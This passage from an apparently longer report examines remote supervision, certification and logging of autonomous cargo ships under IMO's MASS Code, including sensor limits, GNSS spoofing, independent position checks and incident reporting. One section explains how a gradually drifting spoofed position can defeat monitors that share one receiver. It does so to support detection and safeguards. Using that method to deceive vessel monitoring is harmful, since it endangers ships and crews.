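The choice of images probably explains this. The researchers removed images that were badly blurred or had no ship in them, and people labelled only the ships they could see. A ship completely hidden by fog would have no label, so missing it would not lower a detector's score. The fog images contain 2.9 labelled ships on average, compared with 4.0 in the normal ones. The test therefore shows that the detectors cope with fog when a person can still see the ship, but it leaves out thicker fog, which gives a supervisor more reason to worry.

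A ship's size in the image affected detection far more than the weather did. The best detector scored 88.4 for large ships but only 56.7 for those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels, a drop about five times as large as the one in rain. With a wide-angle camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees, a boat 6 metres long and 2 metres high falls below that size beyond about 200 metres. The coastal ship covers that distance in about half a minute.

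Shrinking images makes small ships even harder to detect. When Liang, Bao and colleagues reduced the images for one detector from 1,333 by 800 pixels to 640 by 640, its score for small ships dropped from 34.5 to 3.7. An owner who shrinks images to save computing power may therefore miss small boats first.

*Dynamic Object Detection in Maritime Navigation Scenarios Based on Vision–Radar Fusion* reports that, in fog tests, combining the camera with radar improved recall, the share of real objects detected, by 31 per cent over the camera alone but by only 9 per cent over the radar alone. Most of the useful information apparently came from the radar. A ship in fog may therefore have two working sensors but little ability to check one against the other.

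### One false position on every screen

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ship. A jammer blocks them with noise, and the receiver usually reports that it has lost its position. A spoofer transmits imitation signals, and the receiver may calculate a false position from them and report it as valid.

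Suppose the coastal ship is heading north at 12 knots when a spoofer takes over its receiver. The false position matches the true one at first, then shifts east of it by half a metre every second. The automation treats the shift as eastward drift and steers slightly west to compensate. After five minutes the ship is 150 metres west of its planned track, the most its approval allows. After ten minutes it is 300 metres west, but the measured cross-track error has stayed close to zero.

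The chart display and the AIS transmitter take the ship's position from the same receiver. If that position is wrong, the chart still shows the ship on its track, and a coastal station relays the same wrong position from the AIS broadcast to the ROC. A monitor that compares the track, the chart and the broadcast would find no disagreement. Nor would a copy of the ship's software running ashore on the same data. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that appear to back one another up.

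The false position leaves one small trace in the ship's heading. To stay on the false track, the ship has to point almost 5 degrees west of north, as if a one-knot current were pushing it east. On a coast with strong tides, the software would not flag that heading and the supervisor would not find it strange.

Cruder interference is easier to detect. The maritime analysis company Windward found that ships' reported positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, up from 600 in late 2024 (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). A simple speed check would reject such a jump, but the ship would then need another way to find its position.

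### Accidents linked to interference

Schuler reports that the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, close to the Saudi port of Jeddah, on 10 May 2025. Windward considers spoofing the likely cause. According to gCaptain, a British service that passes security warnings to shipping had received several matching reports of interference in the Red Sea the day before the grounding, with disruptions lasting hours.

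Three days after the grounding, The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) still described the ship's location as a growing mystery and quoted an analyst who called its AIS track highly erratic. The tracking company Pole Star Global had a satellite image of the ship from the day of the grounding and attributed the broadcast positions farther south to interference rather than movement.

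This is good evidence that interference corrupted the ship's broadcasts, but weaker evidence of why it ran aground. The broadcasts do not show which position the officers were using or whether they checked it by radar. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* explains that a false position can mislead officers who rely on an electronic chart because the display shows no obvious error. It also notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed spoofing as the cause.

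The cause of the collision between the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025 is even less clear. Inside GNSS describes interference as a possible factor in the course changes that led to it. But the crews may also have turned to avoid each other and steered into each other's path, as sometimes happens when tired or inexperienced officers misjudge an encounter at night.

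The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) describes the crash of an air ambulance in New Mexico in May 2026, which killed four people. The preliminary accident report confirms that the US military was jamming satellite signals in the area at the time, and finds that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation.

Shipowners should prepare for interference before its cause is proven. In October 2025, the maritime security centre of the European Union's naval operation Atalanta (MSCIO, 2025) warned masters not to trust a recent fall in reports, because a single loss of positioning in a confined area can be very dangerous.

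### Checking a position without satellites

A useful check needs information from another source. The coastal ship has three ways to get it, each with its own weakness.

Radar can check a vessel's reported position by measuring the distance to a fixed object on the chart. In the spoofing example, after ten minutes the false position is 1,000 metres from a beacon to the west, but the radar measures 700 metres. The 300-metre difference is far larger than normal radar error. The check needs a suitable object within range, and the software has to identify which echo comes from that object.

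An echo sounder measures the depth of water under the ship. If the charted depth at the reported position is 40 metres and the sounder reads 25 after correction for the tide, then the chart, the position or the sounding is wrong, or more than one of them is. This check works best over a sloping seabed. Over a flat one, the depth 300 metres away may be the same, so the check can miss a position error of that size. Beside a steep reef, the warning may come too late.

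Inertial navigation starts from a known position and adds up the ship's movements, which it measures with accelerometers and gyroscopes. It needs no outside signal, but its error grows with time. A unit that drifts by one nautical mile an hour could be 300 metres out after ten minutes, as much as the false displacement, so it would be of little use here. A unit ten times as accurate would be about 30 metres out and would reveal the false displacement.

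Many inertial systems continually correct their position using satellite data. If a false satellite position moves slowly enough, it can shift the inertial position too, so the monitor needs a second position calculated without satellite data.

Chapter 20 of IMO's Code applies the same principle to fires, calling for the means of confirming a fire to be independent of the means of detecting it. The Code's chapter on navigation has no matching provision for a ship's position, but an owner could adopt one and require a second, independent source for every satellite position near land. If the two positions differ, the ship should keep clear of the hazards around both until somebody finds out which is right.

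### What a person ashore no longer notices

An officer on the bridge has other ways to notice trouble, many of which need no display. Some of them have substitutes ashore.

| Cue on board | What it can reveal | Possible substitute | What the substitute may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Poor stability, or contact with the seabed | Motion sensors | A change that no alert covers |
| Sound | Fog signals, shouts, shifting cargo | Microphones | Faint sounds in wind and engine noise |
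| Vibration | A rope around the propeller, a worn bearing | Vibration sensors on machinery | Trouble where there is no sensor |
| Smell | Hot wiring, leaking fuel | Smoke and gas detectors | Substances they cannot detect |
| View from the bridge | Small boats, lights, changes in the sea | Cameras | Fine detail, and anything outside the picture |

The loss of sound matters most in fog, when other ships sound their horns because nobody can see them. The collision regulations require a lookout by hearing as well as by sight, and IMO expects autonomous ships to comply. As for sight, each pixel of the wide-angle camera in the earlier example covers almost two minutes of arc, while a person with normal eyesight can make out details about half that size without binoculars.

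Some sensors can improve on the cues they replace if the owner uses them well. A ship rolls more slowly as it becomes less stable. Its natural roll period varies with 1 ÷ √*GM*, where *GM*, the metacentric height, measures how strongly the ship returns upright. If *GM* halves, a ten-second roll period lengthens to about 14 seconds. A motion sensor can measure the change that an experienced officer might only feel.

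The owner could catch a wrong cargo weight by comparing the measured roll period with the one expected from the calculated stability. The comparison works best in gentle seas, because in regular waves the ship may roll at the waves' period instead of its own.

Under section 18.2.4 of the Code, remote operators should know when conditions on the ship or in the ROC deviate from the operational envelope. The chapter also calls for "sufficient and accurate" data, but it does not list the cues that an operator loses by leaving the ship or specify which need a substitute. Research gives designers little help with that choice. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction* (2025), a review of studies on autonomous and remotely operated ships, found consistent gaps in knowledge about moving work from ship to shore.

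In the spoofing example, the ship exceeds its cross-track limit after five minutes and nobody in the ROC knows. The arrangement does not meet section 18.2.4, even though every display works and every reading is within its limit. A flag state could test for this during sea trials, with a crew on board to keep the ship safe. Engineers would gradually shift the position that the navigation software receives and measure how far the ship strays before the supervisor gets an alert.

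### Whether a change of course is justified

A ship that leaves its planned route may be avoiding a boat the supervisor has not noticed or reacting to a ghost echo, and the two look the same on a chart. The Boundaries of Autonomy project studied whether people ashore can detect and diagnose a dangerous deviation in time to act. According to KTH's *BOAUT*, researchers at the Stockholm technical university led the project in 2020 and 2021, with funding from Lloyd's Register and the University of York.

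University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes how researchers defined an operational design domain for monitoring ships near the coast and checked it in simulation and in real conditions. They then worked out what a remote operations centre could be expected to contribute to safety, on the idea that an operator ashore may have information the ship lacks, such as what other vessels plan to do. They used this to develop tools and scenarios for shadow trials with maritime practitioners, in which participants generally follow events as they would at work but don't control the ship.

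The trials raised three main concerns. Operators could be blamed for an accident they had no meaningful influence over. They also needed a way to add their own knowledge to the automation's reasoning without taking full control of the ship. Finally, the researchers saw no settled way to include information from untrusted sources, such as members of the public, in the operators' shared picture.

An alternative to full control would help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the coastal ship makes 100 unexplained turns, of which 95 are justified and 5 result from bad data. An operator who judges 90% of each kind correctly will override, on average, 9.5 justified turns and 4.5 faulty ones. About two in three overrides would therefore cancel a turn the ship needed to make. It would be safer if the operator could first tell the software that a certain echo is probably false, or request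 a lower speed while both gather more evidence.

According to the university's summary, the project "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect and diagnose hazardous deviations in time. The results it lists support a weaker conclusion, because they consist of a safety concept and a set of concerns, with no figures for how often operators were right or how long they took. They don't show how well a supervisor would do when watching several ships, or when every screen shows the same false position.

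### What nobody ashore can confirm alone

A remote supervisor cannot reliably answer some questions about a ship from the ship's own data, even when the link is working, because a fault may have affected that data. The supervisor needs evidence from a source that the same fault cannot have affected.

| Question | Why the ship's data may not answer it | Evidence that could |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ship where it reports? | Track, chart and AIS use one receiver | A radar fix, a depth check or a shore radar |
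| Is the water ahead empty? | A missed boat leaves no record | A shore radar, or a lookout on another vessel |
| Is another ship where its AIS puts it? | The broadcast repeats what the sender's equipment supplies | A radar echo or a camera picture |
| Was the last turn justified? | The software explains the turn with the data that caused it | A sensor that played no part in the decision |
| Is a compartment free of fire or flooding? | A failed detector can look like a normal reading | A different type of detector, or a person on board |

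A member of the public who phones to report a ship heading for a beach may be the supervisor's only independent source. The caller could be mistaken or malicious, so the supervisor should check the report against the radar and the depth before changing course. If there is room, the supervisor can order the ship to slow down at once.

Sometimes supervisors have no independent source to check the ship's sensors against. On a rough evening with a low sun, far from any shore radar, a small boat without AIS may lie directly ahead of the coastal ship. The radar may have filtered it out along with the waves, and the camera may be facing into the glare. Nobody ashore can then confirm that the water is clear, so the owner has to decide before the voyage whether the ship should slow down in such conditions or stay in port.

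## Records, incidents and renewed approval

A supervisor has minutes to decide whether the water ahead is clear, but the owner and the flag state can spend weeks on the ship's records. They can therefore investigate questions that nobody could settle during a watch, such as whether the visibility limit was too generous, whether an update made the ship pass other vessels more closely, or whether supervisors still take over in time. Their findings depend on what the ship has stored, who may see it and whether anyone has a duty to review it.

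### A voluntary code for some cargo ships

The MASS Code, adopted by IMO in May 2026, took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. Most of its provisions set out what an owner "should" do, and each government decides whether to apply them. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, remains binding.

IMO limits the Code to cargo ships under SOLAS and their ROCs, and the Code applies only where the flag state considers compliance with existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries, other government ships in non-commercial service and high-speed cargo craft.

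The MASS Code does not yet cover passenger ships. Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that IMO will consider them as it gains experience with the voluntary version. The *MF Estelle*, a small electric ferry that began carrying passengers in Stockholm in 2023, is therefore outside the Code. The naval drone boats described below are also outside it, although both kinds of vessel could provide useful experience. Morgan also describes the Code as covering four degrees of autonomy, but the adopted text contains no such scale. It calls for identifying which functions are autonomous or remotely operated in each mode of operation.

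IMO (2026) plans to develop a mandatory version of the voluntary Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, governments are meant to test the voluntary Code in an experience-building phase. The Maritime Safety Committee has not yet decided on the framework for that phase, and its next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)*, 2026). The U.S. Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework at that session, but IMO says only that a working group will meet to develop it.

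### Certificates and surveys

A ship approved under the Code carries a MASS Safety Certificate. An attached record describes the ship's operational envelope, fallback states and approved ROCs. Each ROC needs a separate certificate for every ship it operates. Both certificates follow the same survey cycle as other SOLAS certificates, with an initial survey, annual and intermediate surveys, and a renewal survey, normally after five years.

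The ship's annual and intermediate surveys should include, as appropriate, an inspection of the operational records of the autonomous and remotely operated systems. This gives a surveyor a reason to ask for the coastal ship's passing distances or the number of times it entered fallback. The equivalent rule for the ROC does not mention records, although an owner would learn from the ROC how quickly supervisors respond. However, IMO expects the ROC to keep its data in tamper-proof storage, so a surveyor could still ask for the data.

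A certificate lapses if the owner misses a survey, if a required endorsement is missing or if the ship changes flag. The Code does not set a number of interventions or fallbacks that would cause a certificate to lapse. A poor record therefore affects the approval only if a surveyor or the flag state concludes that the ship no longer complies or is no longer fit for its service.

IMO allows an approval to include conditions for maintaining the agreed level of safety, so the owner and the flag state can agree on more definite terms in advance. The coastal ship's approval might require a review if the ship spends more than 8 per cent of a season in a degraded state, or if more than 1 per cent of test takeovers are late. Without such limits, the owner and the flag state could argue at length after a bad season about how serious the problems were.

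New ships can begin operating before final approval. The flag state may issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area once the owner has tested the individual systems and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. During this trial period the ship should have additional safeguards, such as operating in a different mode from the one planned for normal service. Simulation may supply part of the evidence but should not replace full-scale tests.

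### Changes that reopen the approval

Several provisions of the Code apply after a change. They refer to the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works and includes its operational envelope. The examples in the table are invented.

| Change | What IMO asks for | Example for the coastal ship |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to hardware, software, operations or management | Re-evaluation of the concept of operations | A new camera |
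| A change that alters the concept of operations | A repeat of the affected part of the risk assessment | A traffic limit of 12 ships instead of 8 |
| A major repair or modification, including some software updates | An additional survey | New collision-avoidance software |
| A change to the ship's list of ROCs | An additional survey of the ship | A second ROC for night watches |
| A second ship at a ROC approved for one | Possibly a review of the approval's assumptions | A sister ship |

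The sister ship shows why such a review matters. Suppose the flag state approved the coastal ship on the assumption that its supervisor could always respond at once. In the earlier example, each ship takes up 5 per cent of the supervisor's time near a port. If the sister ship is equally demanding, about one alert in 20 from the coastal ship will arrive while the supervisor is busy with it. The assumption behind the coastal ship's approval is then no longer true, even though nothing on board has changed.

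IMO says a second ship "may" make a review necessary, but its manning rules are firmer. Every ship should have its own document stating the minimum crew or remote operators it needs. A ROC with several ships should also have a master plan for watches and other tasks. Each flag state that issued one of those documents should approve the plan. If the coastal ship were Norwegian and its sister Swedish, both countries' authorities would have to approve it.

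Section 10.2 calls for testing and assurance of software's "continued effectiveness" throughout its life. IMO does not say how often to test or how much worse a new version may perform than the old one. An update calls for an additional survey if it is major and may affect the system's compatibility, security or stability. An owner could therefore treat each of a series of small updates as minor and never trigger a survey, even if their combined effect was large.

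The paperwork after a change might not include new test results. IMO's table of approval documents lists the risk assessment, task allocation and several other documents to be updated during operation, but not the test plan or test reports. The flag state can still ask for them, and an additional survey may include tests.

These rules cover drift poorly because it happens without anyone deciding to change anything. The camera window may get dirty, or other companies may put more ferries on the route, while the ship's documents stay the same. IMO mentions changes to "initial assumptions", but the owner can detect such a change only if the assumption is specific. The owner can test whether "the camera detects a small boat at 1,200 metres or more" is still true, but people could disagree about whether "the camera performs adequately".

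### What the log has to contain

Under section 9.10 of the Code, logs should be detailed enough to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decisions. The data should remain available for at least 30 days and survive an incident. The flag state and marine investigators can request the data. The existing SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

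If the coastal ship turned towards a fishing boat, an investigator reconstructing that decision would need the software version, the sensor data the software received, the objects it detected and the limits in force at the time, as well as the ship's track. The ROC's log should show what was on the supervisor's screen, when each alert appeared and which commands the supervisor sent.

The ship's and the ROC's clocks also have to agree. Suppose the ship records the time of an alert, the ROC records when the supervisor takes control, and the ship's clock runs 60 seconds ahead of the ROC's. A takeover that took 120 seconds would then appear to have taken only 60, and the investigator might wrongly rule out a slow response.

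The minimum of thirty days of records is enough for an investigation that starts promptly after a collision, but too short for finding drift. In that time, salt on the coastal ship's camera would reduce its detection range by about 86 metres, far less than the normal daily variation. If the owner kept only the minimum, a surveyor at the annual survey would also see records from only 8 per cent of the year, and a survey in August would include no winter voyages.

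The most useful data can be kept for longer at little cost. At the rates in the earlier example, the ship's position, speed and machinery data fill about 79 gigabytes a year, which fits on a small disk. The four camera streams would fill 7.8 terabytes in 30 days and about 95 terabytes in a year. The owner could therefore keep the numerical data for the ship's whole life, but limit the stored video to alerts, interventions, close encounters and a random sample of the rest.

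### A clause that did not survive

Spain, United Arab Emirates, United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS)'s *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) quotes a clause from an earlier draft of the Code. Under that clause, the ship would have automatically stored each operation in a degraded state and each fallback response of its navigation system, with the time, on board and at the ROC as appropriate.

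The four sponsors proposed deleting the clause and related ones on navigation records because they believed the general logging rules already covered them. The adopted Code does not include the clause. The ship should still log enough data to reconstruct its operations, but no provision explicitly requires it to record every degraded state and fallback and when each occurred.

The difference matters most for degraded states. IMO wants an alert whenever a ship enters fallback, so a stored alert would usually show when that happened, but a degraded state may have to be worked out later from sensor data. If visibility moves back and forth across the camera's 2,000-metre limit for an hour, one owner might report a single 60-minute degraded episode and another 12 short ones totalling 25 minutes. The deleted clause would have given investigators an automatic list to start from, though it would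 not have settled how to count the episodes.

Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS also suggested giving port and coastal states access to the logs on request, but the adopted section names only the flag state and marine investigation authorities. If the coastal ship repeatedly stopped in a busy foreign strait, the country bordering the strait could get the logs under this section only if it was investigating an accident. Otherwise, it would have to ask the flag state or rely on its own law.

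### The company's part

Between surveys, the company that operates the ship has to review its own performance, and IMO wants it to check whether its procedures and risk controls work. Chapter 11 adds autonomous and remote functions to the company's safety management system, the procedures that ships already need under the International Safety Management Code. The list of emergency preparations includes monitoring the performance of autonomous functions, but the owner has good reason to do this all year round.

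A company other than the shipowner may run the ROC, with its own safety management system and certificates, so the evidence of a problem could be split between two companies' logs. If supervisors begin to take 170 seconds to respond instead of 120, the ROC's log will show slower responses and the ship's log will show later turns. The ROC company might see no harm in the delay, and the shipowner might blame the navigation software. The two companies would do well to agree on how to combine their logs before an incident, since IMO already wants them to document how they divide their tasks.

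### What deployed vessels have shown

The *MF Estelle* started service with a person on board who could take over, and the best-known Norwegian cargo ships still had people on board in 2025. Records from such voyages are useful evidence of how well the automation works with someone close by, but weaker evidence of how well it would work under supervision from a ROC. Before supervision of the *Estelle* could move to a ROC, a safety analysis would need to identify what the person on board notices and does, and then test whether an operator ashore could do the same in time.

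Japan has gone further in testing the whole arrangement. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes trials with four vessels and two ROCs in the second stage of the country's MEGURI 2040 project. Russia also submitted general results from autonomous ships under its flag. The report gives no operating hours, interventions or fallbacks for either country, so a rate can't be calculated from it. The Code does not create a public register of such figures.

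Some of the clearest failures have occurred in US Navy tests and become public through the press. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side and ran over its deck. To find which step failed, an investigator would need to know whether the second boat detected the first, whether it alerted anyone, and how much time was left before the collision when it did. A faster supervisor would have made no difference if the second boat never detected the stalled one, but if an operator received an alert in time, the investigator would look at the takeover of control.

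The link was clearly the step that failed in the Starlink outage described earlier, which interrupted another Navy test in August 2025. The shore received nothing from the vessels for almost an hour, so an investigator would have to rely mainly on the logs stored on board. This is a strong reason for a ship to keep a full log on board even when it normally sends the same data ashore.

### Crash reports and weapon systems

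Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes to it if automated driving was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies have five days to report serious crashes. The agency publishes the data, which allowed Jang to compare incidents from different companies. The order leaves out most near misses and interventions, but shipping has no comparable public record even of collisions.

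Operators that are required to report incidents may still leave out important facts. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty. Under the MASS Code, authorities get logged data "upon request", so they too could miss important information if they did not know to ask for it.

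The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to complete an engagement within a time frame and area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

This resembles an operational envelope with a fallback, but adds a time limit. A ship could use a similar limit. For example, permission for unattended sailing could expire after two hours unless the supervisor renews it. The fallback is harder to apply to ships, because a weapon system can often end an engagement by holding fire, while a ship that stops may drift or obstruct other traffic. A ship also needs a working link to ask for more input.

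The directive is more specific than the MASS Code about updates. After a change, testers must repeat earlier software tests to check that safety features have not become worse. But the directive governs the use of force, not navigation, and does not cover unarmed vessels, so it offers little guidance on how a naval survey boat should avoid a fishing boat.

### What the experience-building phase could collect

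The committee will have several proposals to choose from in December. IMO lists a South Korean proposal for three stages, modelled on an earlier trial period for ballast water rules, and a Japanese proposal for three categories of feedback on a standard form. One Sea, an industry association, wants standardised data and strict deadlines so that the mandatory Code is ready on time. These ideas are compatible, although a short deadline would leave less time to observe rare failures.

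*IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)* (Shahbakhsh, 2026) warns that evidence from narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence. The paper recommends that reports include near misses, unsafe states, failed transfers of control and procedures that did not work. Reports should also record the ship's surroundings, where its master and operators were, whether it was in a degraded or fallback state, and how long it spent in each mode. Written explanations would help show why an event happened.

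The time spent in each mode is particularly important because it is needed to turn the number of failures into a rate. Six failed handovers in 60 attempts would be alarming, while six in 6,000 might be acceptable in open water. The form should therefore ask for the number of successful handovers. It could also ask for the time of every degraded state and fallback, which would recover much of what the deleted clause would have provided.

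Voluntary reporting may still give too favourable a picture. Suppose ten ships each sail 1,000 hours. Six enter fallback twice each, and the other four enter it 20 times each. If only the owners of the first six report, the published rate is 2 fallbacks per 1,000 hours, while the true rate is 9.2. Flag states could prevent this by making the reports a condition of approval for every autonomous ship they register.
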